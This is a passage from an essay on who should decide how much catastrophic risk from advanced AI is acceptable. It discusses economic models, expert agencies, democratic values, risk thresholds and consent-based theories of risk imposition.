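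These patients were considering the same device and the same risks, so better engineering data would not have resolved their disagreement. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that a regulator deciding for everyone could combine the groups' preferences according to their size. That is reasonable, but it is a rule for how much influence each group of patients gets, and a medical statistician has no special authority to choose it.

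### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to the largest possible missed danger. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, advanced AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use the AI before stopping.

To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life. A value of a statistical life of about $10 million implies roughly $250,000 per year for an American with 40 years left, or about six times what the average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but brings a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6%. The gain is larger than the expected loss, so society should start.

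As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need for further income. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

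| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Final consumption (today = 1) | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Someone with a γ of 1 should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction, and someone with a γ of 2 only a 4% chance, although both believe the same things about AI. The level of risk matters too. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 12%, more than the 10% gain, and society should not use the AI at all for any γ in the table. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

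A second version of the model has a one-off risk and lets AI improve health as well as income. With a γ of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth alone. If AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%. Longer lives count in the same units as lives lost, so their value does not shrink as people get richer.

A defender of expertise could reply that economists can measure γ by studying how people insure themselves or invest. That would show how people treat ordinary risks to their own incomes, but somebody would still have to decide that the same number should apply to a risk to everyone's survival. Jones himself makes a value judgement here. With a γ of 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. He finds that unappealing, and notes that economists mostly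 use values above 1. He also notes that in the model a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree.

The model also does not settle whose γ should apply to everyone, and neither does expertise in economics. Jones expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble for higher living standards. He told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

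### Shrader-Frechette's criticism

Shrader-Frechette calls the strongest form of the technocratic view *naive positivism*, and names Starr and his fellow engineer Christopher Whipple as proponents. In her account, they hold that experts can estimate risks without making value judgements, and that a single rule can then determine which risks are acceptable. Under such a rule, a regulator might ignore every risk below a certain probability.

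Shrader-Frechette objects that this leaves out the ethical side of risk. Experts often define the "actual" risk of a technology as the average yearly chance that it will kill someone, and dismiss other worries as mere perception. But choosing that definition is a value judgement, because it excludes whether the risk falls fairly and whether people agreed to it. A person who objects to a waste dump on those grounds may understand the death rate perfectly well. Shrader-Frechette argues that evaluating risk needs both science and democratic procedure. She does not think all opinions about risk are equally good, and she criticises scholars who treat risk as purely a social construct.

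Her criticism is persuasive against anyone who thinks a calculation can show by itself that a risk is acceptable. It is less persuasive against Jones, who varies γ to show how much depends on it and says he is not trying to settle whether to stop AI. It also doesn't refute the argument about cars and steel. Even people who think some deaths are worse than others should want a reason for spending over 160 times as much to prevent one death as another. Experts can expose such inconsistencies whatever values the public holds.

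### When an agency may choose

A technocrat can accept that the weights are value judgements and still want an agency to set them. Legislators cannot vote on every drug or aircraft part, so they pass a law with general aims and leave the details to specialists. The agency's authority comes from voters through the legislature, which can change the law if it dislikes the results.

How much this proves depends on how specific the law is. Legislators choose the weights themselves if they tell an agency to treat a missed danger as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but they leave the choice to the agency if they tell it to prevent "unreasonable" risks. They may prefer the vaguer instruction, because officials will then take the blame for unpopular decisions.

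*Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Fjørtoft, 2023) examines when agencies independent of elected politicians can be legitimate. It discusses two standard reasons for having them: specialists may make better-informed decisions, and independence protects long-term policies from politicians who want quick results. Many countries leave interest rates to a central bank, for instance, because a government facing an election might cut them to create a brief boom. Both reasons could apply to AI. A government might also welcome a profitable release before an election and leave its successors to deal with the danger.

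But agencies often defend their independence by saying that their work is purely technical, and Fjørtoft thinks the argument from inductive risk refutes this. Central banks are his main example. Many economists have held that low inflation does not reduce employment in the long run, which makes a strict inflation target look harmless. If they are wrong, a target of zero inflation would put 2.3 million Americans out of work, according to an estimate he cites. A bank that relies on the theory is risking other people's jobs, even if it thinks it is only applying economics.

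Fjørtoft concludes that an agency needs more democratic input the more likely it is to be wrong and the worse its mistakes would be. Where mistakes are unlikely and would do little harm, the agency may only need to be open about its value judgements. He puts central banks in the middle and the EU's border agency, Frontex, among the cases that need much stronger arrangements. Voters should not decide whether a scientific claim is true. Officials should assess the evidence independently but use the public's values to decide which error to risk.

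An AI regulator would be near the top of Fjørtoft's scale, because estimates of AI risk are very uncertain and a missed danger could kill many people. It could still be independent, but technical skill alone would not justify its choice of weights. Fjørtoft gives a reason to limit experts' power, but he does not say exactly how officials should learn the public's values, or how much risk of error is too much for a purely technical agency.

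### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, want regulators to work towards *risk thresholds* for advanced AI, which limit the probability and severity of harm rather than a model's abilities. For example, a threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A company whose model exceeded the threshold might need better safeguards or the regulator's permission to continue.

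Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for stating the limit as a risk. The same limit could apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would avoid the kind of inconsistency found between cars and steel. Setting it in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide, once a model was ready, that whatever risk it posed was acceptable. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set such limits. That is plausible when the alternative is developers, since a regulator does not profit from a release and answers to a government that voters can remove.

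The main obstacle is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Aviation engineers can test a part for thousands of hours and study decades of accidents, but the harm from an AI model depends partly on what criminals will try to do with it and how well their targets defend themselves. A general-purpose model also has far more uses than an aircraft. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that the science is still unsettled, and that most existing standards for managing AI risk were written when systems had narrow uses.

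A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to estimate risks low. Under a limit of 1%, a company that honestly estimates a risk of 2% must pay for more safeguards, while a rival that persuades itself the risk is 0.9% can go ahead. So besides the power to set the limit, a regulator would need evaluators, either its own or independent ones.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues do not yet want release decisions to depend on risk thresholds alone. They suggest using these thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first choose a tolerable level of risk. Analysts would then trace how a model could cause harm and estimate the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. The company would test for that capability, which is easier to measure than the risk.

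With this method, somebody still has to choose the tolerable level. According to Koessler and colleagues, that means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. They note that regulators can consult the public when setting such limits, as the US nuclear regulator did for its safety goals in the early 1980s.

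## Leaving the weights to the public and its representatives

A regulator that consults the public can still ignore the answers. On the democratic view, the public or its elected representatives should themselves decide how bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm. The argument runs like this:

1. How much weight to give each error is a value judgement, which evidence about a model cannot settle.
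2. Releasing a powerful model applies one set of weights to everyone, including people who never use it.
3. Citizens are equals, so nobody's values count for more because that person owns the model or understands it better.
4. When equals disagree about a rule that will bind them all, the fair way to settle it is a procedure that gives each of them an equal say.
5. So the public or its representatives should set the weights.

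Premise 1 excludes questions of fact from the argument. Schroeder says in *The Limits of Democratizing Science* that the public should not vote on whether Covid vaccines prevent infection, but should have a say in how confident we must be that they work before offering them, which is a question about error weights.

For premise 2, Brown (2013), in *The Democratic Control of the Scientific Control of Politics*, offers the philosopher John Dewey's test that a matter is public if it has significant consequences for people not directly involved in it. Brown also takes up Douglas's point that a democracy should not give any institution both authority over outsiders and freedom from outside control. The police have authority but answer to elected governments, while a chess club runs itself but has no power over non-members. A developer that sets the weights for everyone has power over outsiders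 and, on this matter, is about as free from outside control as the chess club.

Premise 4 is the most open to dispute. Someone could accept that people are equals and conclude that nobody may expose a person to a serious risk without that person's agreement, regardless of the vote.

### Schroeder's democratic values

In *Democratic Values*, the philosopher Andrew Schroeder developed a detailed version of this position for science in general. He argues that when scientists must make a value judgement in their work, they should use democratic values, roughly the values of the public or its representatives. If a scientist uses her own values, people who do not share them have little reason to act on her conclusions. People who disagree with democratic values at least had a part in the process that produced them, like voters on the losing side of an election.

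Researchers could find these values through surveys, referendums or organised discussions among citizens, but Schroeder would remove or revise some of the answers. *Filtering* removes politically illegitimate values, such as racist ones. *Laundering* revises values that people have not thought through or that depend on false beliefs. For example, a survey might find that most people consider a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but that many of them think delaying a model never harms patients. Laundering would mean working out what ratio they would choose if they knew which treatments a delay might hold up. Whoever does the laundering has considerable power, because people who disagree about AI often disagree about which beliefs are false.

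Schroeder would have scientific societies identify democratic values, at least in the most important cases, so that each research team does not have to. He also thinks rough knowledge is often enough. Nobody has measured exactly how much evidence the public wants before it accepts that a product is dangerous, but tobacco companies were clearly demanding far more than that when they kept saying that the link between smoking and lung cancer was unproven.

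If the public is split into two camps, Schroeder suggests that there may be two democratic values. Scientists can report a result for each, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs one answer. Suppose half the public favours weights of 1 to 4 and the other half 1 to 99. The first camp's weights imply holding a model back if its chance of being dangerous is above 20%, and the second's if it is above 1%. Averaging these thresholds gives 10.5%, so the developer should release a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous. Averaging the weights instead gives 1 to 51.5 and a threshold of 1.9%, so the developer should hold the same model back. Both methods treat the two camps equally, and no survey can show which is right.

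Schroeder also considers Sally, who is much more cautious about her health than her fellow citizens. When a study using democratic values finds a pesticide safe, he thinks Sally should accept that the government may permit it, but she can reasonably refuse to use it in her own garden. Patients in a hospital that AI-equipped attackers might target can't opt out of the risk in this way.

### Political and ethical approaches

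Schroeder's *Thinking about Values in Science* separates two questions that philosophers had tended to treat as one. The ethical question is which weights are best, and the way to answer it is through moral argument. The political question is which weights a society may legitimately adopt when its members disagree, and answering it usually starts with finding out what they value. The answers can differ, just as a judge may have to enforce a properly passed law that she thinks is mistaken. Two philosophers could therefore both be right if one says that 1 to 99 is the best ratio and the other says that 1 to 20 is the legitimate one.

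A political approach also does not give a vote to everyone with an interest in the outcome. Schroeder gives the example of foreign pesticide manufacturers, who have a stake in American environmental policy but no right to vote on it. Similarly, the weights affect AI developers' income, which is a reason to hear from developers but not to let them decide.

Other philosophers who want public values in science disagree about what the public should settle. Douglas has supported two approaches. In 2005 she wrote that ideally the public would debate contested values and scientists would then apply the result. In a 2009 book she argued that scientists, like everyone else, have a moral duty not to be reckless and so should weigh the consequences of error themselves. Kristen Intemann wants scientists' value judgements to serve aims that the public has endorsed. This works well until those aims conflict,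 because the public can want both faster medical research and protection from cyberattacks without having said how much of one it would give up for the other.

Philip Kitcher judges values by whether people would agree on them if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Cairns notes in *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem* that critics doubt whether this gives scientists any practical guidance. Greg Lusk and Zeynep Pamuk rely on actual deliberation. According to Cairns, Lusk thinks it could produce a set of values for many decisions, while Pamuk expects each uncertain, high-stakes case to need its own. Lusk's version would suit AI better, because developers release new models every few months.

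### When scientists may overrule the public

Democratic values can require scientists to work from judgements they reject. An evaluator who would stop a model at a 1% chance of danger might have to apply a public threshold of 20%. Schroeder thinks this is part of deferring to the public. If you let a friend choose the restaurant, you can still veto the most expensive one in Los Angeles, but if you veto every choice you dislike, you have not let your friend choose. The evaluator can also publish a second analysis that uses her own weights, as long as she labels it clearly.

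But scientists surely should not apply every value the public holds. Schroeder imagines a public that wants a drug study to take white patients' reports of pain at face value but question black patients' reports. He considers two rules that would let scientists refuse, and rejects both.

One rule would excuse scientists from using the public's values when they disagree with them very strongly. Schroeder objects that this protects the wrong people, since the reason to reject racist values is to prevent harm to their victims, not to spare scientists discomfort. The rule would also only permit scientists to reject such values, when they have a duty to do so. The other rule would let scientists refuse whenever the public makes a very serious moral mistake. But scientists disagree about which mistakes are serious, so their own values would again shape the results. And because a mistake is worse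 when it does more harm, a famous laboratory might have to reject a public judgement that an obscure laboratory should accept.

Schroeder proposes that scientists should ignore public values that conflict with the foundations of democratic authority. The majority has authority only because citizens are equals, so it cannot use that authority to deny that some of them are. By this rule, evaluators should refuse to apply a laxer threshold to a model whose dangers would fall mainly on an ethnic minority. But they would have to accept the public giving very little weight to animal welfare, even if that is a grave moral error, because it does not undermine anyone's equality as a citizen.

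Evaluators also could not reject the public's weights as undemocratic just because they were reckless. Suppose most people thought a missed danger no worse than a false alarm, which implies treating a model as dangerous only if the chance of danger is above 50%. Schroeder allows that morality sometimes outweighs democracy. An evaluator who refused to approve a model with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe might well be right, but she would have to admit that she was overriding the public.

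### Democratising only some of the choices

Researchers make so many value judgements that consulting the public on each one would leave them little time for research. Cairns argues that the public needs to settle only some of them, and uses the 2009 swine flu outbreak to show which ones.

In 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) described an influenza pandemic as the worldwide spread of a new virus with "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". When the H1N1 virus began spreading quickly in spring 2009, nobody knew how severe it was. In May the WHO dropped the reference to deaths and illnesses, and in June it declared a pandemic, a signal for governments to start their emergency plans. The virus proved mild, and the Council of Europe criticised the change in wording. The decision to declare a pandemic had rested with the WHO's Director-General, advised by a committee of 15 experts who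 met in private.

Cairns separates the choice of what counts as a pandemic from the choice of how much evidence is enough to declare one. He compares the first to the work of a legislature and the second to the work of a jury. Legislators define slander and answer to voters for the definition. Jurors decide whether the evidence shows that a particular person committed it, and they should ignore public opinion about the defendant. Similarly, the public or its representatives could define a pandemic and leave experts to judge whether an outbreak meets the definition.

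OpenAI both wrote the definition of a "Critical" model and judged whether GPT-6 Astra met it. Under Cairns's scheme, a legislature would write the definition, and evaluators would apply it but could not change it halfway through a case, as the WHO did. But evaluators who agree on what makes a model dangerous may still disagree about whether to stop it at a 1% or a 20% chance of danger, and Cairns's scheme would leave that choice to them. The comparison with a jury is a reason not to, because criminal law also sets the standard of proof. Jurors must acquit unless they are sure beyond reasonable doubt, and they may not decide that a 60% chance of guilt is enough. For AI, the public would need to settle both the definition and the chance of danger at which a model is stopped, which is still much less work than a consultation on every test.

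### Voting, legislating and controlling those who decide

Citizens could vote on the weights, legislators could write a threshold into law, or the public could control the officials who set one.

A referendum could ask how many false alarms people would accept to prevent one missed danger. No politician or official could then substitute a different answer. But voters' choices would depend partly on their factual beliefs about AI. Brown observes that the American healthcare reform debate of 2009 and 2010 was mostly about factual questions, such as what the reform would cost and how many people it would help. Similarly, someone might vote for weights of 1 to 4 only because they think an AI catastrophe would be easy to contain. If that belief were corrected, they might vote differently even though their values hadn't changed.

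Legislators have more time to hear evidence, and voters can remove those who choose badly. California's SB 53, a partial example, defines how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic but leaves developers to decide how likely such a harm must be before they hold a model back. A law could set that probability too, or set the weights and have an agency work out what they imply for each kind of danger.

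Brown doubts that elected politicians are competent to judge technical policy, so he favours controlling the experts who make it. He would give these experts the same responsibilities to the public as judges or legislators. A scientific academy might approve them for their social responsibility as well as their technical skill, and they would have to explain the values behind their decisions. This approach suits choices that are too detailed for a statute, but it is the weakest form of public control over the weights, because the public has no part in the original choice, even if a regulator is dismissed for it after a disaster.

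### Public buy-in in the AI debate

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the Statement on Superintelligence, a prominent demand for public authority over AI, on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". Early supporters included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

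The two conditions roughly match the division between facts and values. Scientists would judge whether the technology was safe, and the public would decide whether to go ahead. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, described the Statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description leaves out the public's role, because even a system that every scientist considered safe would remain banned if most people did not want it.

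The Statement does not define strong buy-in or specify which public must give it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that developers had never asked humanity for its view and that his organisation had, but its poll covered only the United States. The ban would stay in place if the public were evenly divided. This default weights missed dangers heavily, which is defensible if superintelligence could end human life, but the signatories chose it before the public had its say.

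OpenAI supports public control in principle. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that key decisions about AI should be made "via democratic processes" and not only by AI laboratories. He also promised to err on the side of caution when the risks were uncertain. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed in November that the laboratories agree on limits among themselves. OpenAI presented this as a starting point, and such an agreement could come sooner than a law, but it would not give voters a say in how much danger is acceptable.

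Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that neither the companies nor the US government has given the public a real say. In September 2026 President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. Later that month the companies' leaders signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also setting up their own safety body, modelled on the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. Austin points out that nobody would supervise the new body, whereas a government agency supervises the stockbrokers' one.

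Austin calls the administration's position undemocratic, citing polls in which most Americans favour stricter safety rules even if they slow development. But the president has an electoral mandate that polls lack. Schroeder's phrase "the public or its representatives" covers both the people polled and the president, with no obvious way to choose between them when they disagree. An election settles hundreds of issues at once, so a president's victory is weak evidence of how voters would weigh false alarms against missed dangers. A law specifically about AI would be a better guide, but Congress had not passed one.

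### Speed, lobbying and foreign rivals

A legislature could set the weights in advance and would not have to judge each model. Weights of 1 to 99 can apply to a model that nobody has built yet, as long as evaluators can estimate its danger. This addresses the criticism that public control would be too slow for decisions like the release of Astra. Definitions of dangerous abilities would need more frequent revision, so it makes sense to leave more of that work to an agency.

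Companies could also use their money to influence the result. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* questions how democratic decisions would work while AI laboratories put millions of dollars into Super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. This is a serious problem, but leaving the weights to developers would give them for free the influence they now have to spend money to get. The worry better supports limiting political spending, or setting the weights in an open vote that outsiders can scrutinise.

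The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. Austin quotes a US Federal Trade Commission official who said the country had to win the race to superintelligence "absolutely". If American voters chose a danger threshold of 1%, a Chinese company using a 20% threshold might release an equally dangerous model first. Americans would then face the danger anyway and might also fall behind militarily or economically.

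Voters can take foreign competition into account when they choose the weights. Suppose they start at 1 to 99 and then decide that losing ground to a rival would make each false alarm five times as harmful. The weights become 5 to 99 and the danger threshold rises from 1% to 4.8%, so a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous would still be just above it. Foreign competition is therefore a reason to choose different weights, but it doesn't show that someone other than the public should choose them. It does limit what one country's voters can achieve, so OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for international standards alongside national ones.

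### When the majority puts others at risk

Suppose a new model would benefit 80% of voters at little risk to themselves, but attackers could use it to disable the outdated computer systems in hospitals that the other 20% rely on. The majority votes for weights of 1 to 4. The people who would suffer most from a missed danger are outvoted, even though everyone had an equal vote.

Schroeder thinks the complaint is most serious when the same people lose repeatedly, often because they belong to a group society has mistreated. Filtering would remove openly prejudiced values. He also argues that democracy means equal consideration, which need not mean one person, one vote, so the values of an excluded group may deserve more weight than its numbers would give it.

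Cairns doubts that scientists could reliably protect minorities using a rough estimate of what most people want. Political systems protect them through institutions designed for particular places, such as electoral districts that give thinly populated regions more representation. Deliberation helps if a decision needs near-unanimous support, because dissenters can then hold out for a compromise. But outside relationships can keep people from dissenting. In the WHO's assembly, where every member state formally has an equal voice, a poor country may be unwilling to oppose its creditors.

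Schroeder's extra weight would also leave out many people exposed to AI. The patients in the example may come from every part of society and win most other votes. They have not been excluded as a group, so they would get no extra weight, and they would bear the risk because other people voted to accept it.

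## Requiring the consent of the people exposed

The outvoted patients could reply that the majority had no right to vote on their safety. On this view, nobody may impose a serious risk on other people without their free and informed consent, so the authority to weigh the two errors belongs to *the people exposed* to a missed danger. Shrader-Frechette defends a rule of this kind, arguing that technological risks require consent just as medical experiments do.

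### What consent would require

The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent essential in medical research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that the requirement lets a single patient or research participant with no expertise veto some procedures, even against the wishes of many other people.

For consent to count, researchers must tell people what they propose to do, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. Those people must understand the information, be capable of making a decision, and agree without deception or pressure. They must also be free to refuse or to change their minds later. Pressure can come from circumstances as well as threats. Shrader-Frechette notes that a prisoner promised early release for joining a risky trial is probably not consenting freely.

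A developer might want to release a model about as good at breaking into computers as GPT-6 Astra. Attackers might use the model against a hospital with 10,000 patients and outdated equipment. To get the patients' consent, the developer would have to tell each of them how likely the model is to be dangerous, how often its safeguards failed in tests, and what happens on a ward when the computers stop working. It would have to check that patients understood, and the hospital could not give worse care to those who refused. Because patients could withdraw their consent, the developer would also have to be able to take the model back, which it could do if the model ran only on its own computers but not if it had published the model for anyone to download. It would have to repeat the process at every other hospital, bank and power company at risk.

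Under a rule like this, the most cautious person sets the weights. If 9,999 patients would accept a 5% chance of danger and one would accept no more than 0.1%, the danger threshold is 0.1%. That patient regards a missed danger as 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and the same ratio then applies to the other 9,999.

Patients might also refuse for reasons unrelated to the weights. Asveld (2006) points out in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* that doctors and patients usually agree on the aim of treatment, whereas people often disagree about the aim of a technology. Some opponents of 3G phone masts objected that the new masts provided only a luxury, since existing masts already handled calls and messages. Someone asked to accept a risk from AI might likewise want to discuss whether the model was worth building.

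### Consent by other means

Nobody could obtain actual consent on this scale. MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, considers consent a more promising way to justify central decisions that impose risks than appeals to justice, rights or efficiency. But he accepts that actual consent is impossible when a decision affects large numbers of people, so he turns to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to. He describes three models of consent and finds that the more a model could justify, the more controversial it is.

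People give *tacit consent* when their behaviour shows agreement that they never state, as when someone joins a card game whose rules everyone knows. Using an AI product might count as tacit consent to some of its risks, such as bad advice, if the user knows about them and could easily do without the product. But using the product is poor evidence of consent to the model's release. A user who gives up the model is still exposed to attacks by other users, so she may reasonably take the benefits while wishing the company had never released it. The hospital's patients may never have used the model.

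Living in a country that permits the model is even weaker evidence of consent. Shrader-Frechette discusses coal miners in Appalachia, a region of the eastern United States where absentee companies controlled the only jobs and 80% of the land and mineral rights. Miners could avoid dangerous work only by leaving home or going without a job, so she doubts that they accepted the risk freely, even for higher wages. Emigrating is usually harder than leaving a mining region, and it may not help, since an attacker can attack a hospital abroad just as easily.

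The miners illustrate what she calls the consent dilemma. People with enough education and money to give genuine consent to a dangerous job tend to refuse it, while those who accept often lack information or alternatives. Treating every signature as consent would therefore tend to shift risks onto the poor.

With *representative consent*, someone with authority to speak for the people exposed agrees on their behalf. Elected politicians are the obvious candidates, but an election is very unlike a medical consent procedure. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians observes that nobody requires voters to know who the other candidate is, let alone to understand the evidence. And while a relative deciding for an unconscious patient should ask what the patient would want, politicians must balance the patient's interests against other people's, which is what defenders of a consent requirement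 want to prevent. A patients' association might do better, but it could not speak for people who do not yet know that they will need a hospital.

*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as having full information or not knowing their own place in society. It can cover millions of people at once, but Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that philosophers have not shown what those people would accept. John Rawls thought that people ignorant of their own position would guard against ending up in the worst one, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever was best on average. People choosing as Rawls expected might reject an AI model that could kill some of them to make others richer, while people choosing as Harsanyi expected might accept it if the average gain was large enough. Hansson adds that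 if everyone agrees only because a philosopher has given them all the same rule for choosing, their agreement adds nothing to the justification the rule provides.

The disagreement is likely to last, because reasonable people differ in how much they care about the worst that could happen. *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* (Jonker, 2020) gives the examples of insurance and gambling, which both typically lose the customer money on average. People buy insurance to avoid a disaster and gamble for the chance of a big win. A developer that tries to imagine what patients would accept may assume they share its own attitude to risk.

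### The paralysis problem

Requiring actual consent could also forbid almost everything, because almost everything people do puts someone at risk. Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*. Hansson points out that one resident could stop another from driving through town, and the driver could stop that resident from heating a house with coal. He calls the result a "society of stalemates". Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, similarly argues that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict people's freedom to act, and cites Samuel Scheffler's 1985 essay on the role of consent in making risky activities legitimate.

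Sometimes a veto would rule out every option. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The factory could send in the only qualified repairman, who would fix the leak but have a 90% chance of dying afterwards, or it could let the gas out, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 with the repair and 10 with the release. Hansson uses the example to ask whether a decision-maker must always minimise expected deaths, but it also shows a problem with universal consent, because the repairman could veto one plan and any neighbour could veto the other. Holding back an AI model could create a similar conflict if the people who defend hospital networks need it to find flaws before attackers do.

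Limiting the rule to serious risks would exempt most driving, but someone would then have to decide how likely a death must be for a risk to count as serious. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw no principled way for a believer in rights to draw that line. Under traditional theories of rights, stealing even a pin is a violation. These theories set no minimum size of harm, so it is hard to see how they could set a minimum probability.

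Nozick also explored allowing people to impose some risks without asking, as long as they compensate anyone who loses by it. He defined full compensation as leaving the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. Drivers could then drive without everyone's permission and pay for the injuries they caused, which would end the stalemate. But Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds significant practical problems with both setting a threshold and relying on compensation. He concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold should be.

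Some risks are also unacceptable even with compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines someone who loads five bullets into a six-chambered gun, aims at a stranger's legs and pulls the trigger once, ready to pay for any injury. This is clearly wrong, even if the money would fully make up for the injury. Nozick himself noticed that people may still fear being hurt when they know they would be fully compensated. Money can therefore replace consent only for activities that are acceptable on other grounds.

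Steigleder is more hopeful that a theory of rights can solve the problem. He gives people a right not to face risks without sufficient reason, and a limited right to do things that put others at risk. A general ban on some activities, such as driving, would take away too much freedom. Other activities would do too much damage to well-being if they were generally permitted, so anyone who wants to impose those risks needs a sufficient reason. Releasing a model that can break into hospital networks seems to need such a reason, since a ban would affect far fewer people's daily lives than a ban on driving. But patients would lose their veto, because a developer with a sufficient reason could release the model even if they refused.

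### Hansson's rule: a fair system of risks

Hansson also starts from a right not to be put at risk and asks when something else can override it. He reaches his answer by correcting a series of simpler rules.

Hansson provisionally accepts a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Such a system lets people exchange risks. Drivers, for example, endanger one another and all gain from being able to drive. Someone may also live near a factory whose products she never buys, while buying goods from another factory that endangers people elsewhere. He rejects two simpler rules. Allowing any risk whose total benefit outweighs it would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the sake of distant customers. Requiring the benefit to outweigh the risk for each person exposed would protect the neighbours, but it would also let people stop strangers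 from driving past their homes.

That still allows a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule is therefore that nobody should face a risk unless it is part of an *equitable* system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

The last change could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose AI-assisted diagnosis prevents 4 deaths a year for every 20,000 patients at old public hospitals, while the chance of a cyberattack adds 1 expected death. Each patient there gains overall. At well-protected private clinics, better diagnosis prevents 40 deaths for every 20,000 patients, with no added danger. Everyone is better off, but the public patients bear all the risk and get a tenth of the benefit that private patients get. The rule without the word "equitable" would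 permit this, and Hansson's final version probably would not. To make the system fairer, developers could pay to replace the old computers and give the model to the hospitals' security staff before anyone else. The government could also extend the better diagnosis to public hospitals.

People who never use AI may still gain from new medicines, cheaper services or more secure software. But Hansson's rule requires an advantage for each person, so an average gain is not enough. A patient cured by an AI-designed drug may gain much more than they lose, while a healthy person who loses a job to AI may not.

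The answer also depends on what counts as the system. If it is all modern technology, almost everyone gains from it, and a developer could defend nearly any release by pointing to vaccines and electricity. If it is one model, many people exposed to its dangers will gain nothing, and the rule becomes almost as strict as the one that would stop traffic. A reasonable middle course would be to define the system as the AI models that a society permits and the arrangements for sharing their benefits. Hansson leaves such details open and calls the rule a preliminary proposal.

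He says that his approach treats each person as a sovereign individual. Anyone who wants to put a particular Ms Smith at risk must justify exposing her, and showing that total benefits exceed total risks is not enough. That gives her much more protection than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But she cannot refuse the risk if the system is equitable and she gains from it, and someone else may have decided that it is equitable.

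### Judging complaints before or after the outcome

Contractualists also ask whether a risk can be justified to each person. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, so the small conveniences of a million users cannot add up to outweigh one patient's death.

Risk complicates the comparison because nobody knows in advance who will die. Some contractualists judge complaints before the outcome (*ex ante*), when each patient can complain only of a small chance of death. Others judge the complaints that would exist after the outcome (*ex post*), including that of a patient who was killed.

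Endörfer explains the dispute with an example in which ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a lifetime risk of one in a million of severe injury from falling debris, so about ten of them will be hurt. Flying is allowed if complaints are judged before anyone is hurt, because each person's complaint is tiny compared with what a traveller would lose if governments banned flying. If complaints are judged afterwards, flying is forbidden, because losing an arm is worse than missing out on flights.

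Critics object that judging complaints afterwards would ban much of ordinary life. In *The Luckless and the Doomed*, Holm (2018) still defends this approach as viable. Endörfer thinks compensation makes the approach much less restrictive. If $500,000 fully makes up for an injury, and every victim receives it, the injured no longer have the strongest complaint and flying can continue.

He then asks whether airlines should pay for exposure or only for actual harm. They could give $500,000 to each person injured, or 50 cents in advance to everyone under a flight path and nothing more. Either scheme would cost about $5 million. The two are equally good for someone who cares only about the average payout, so Endörfer argues that contractualists who judge complaints before any harm occurs cannot insist on paying the injured. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm,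 that his 50 cents had settled the matter.

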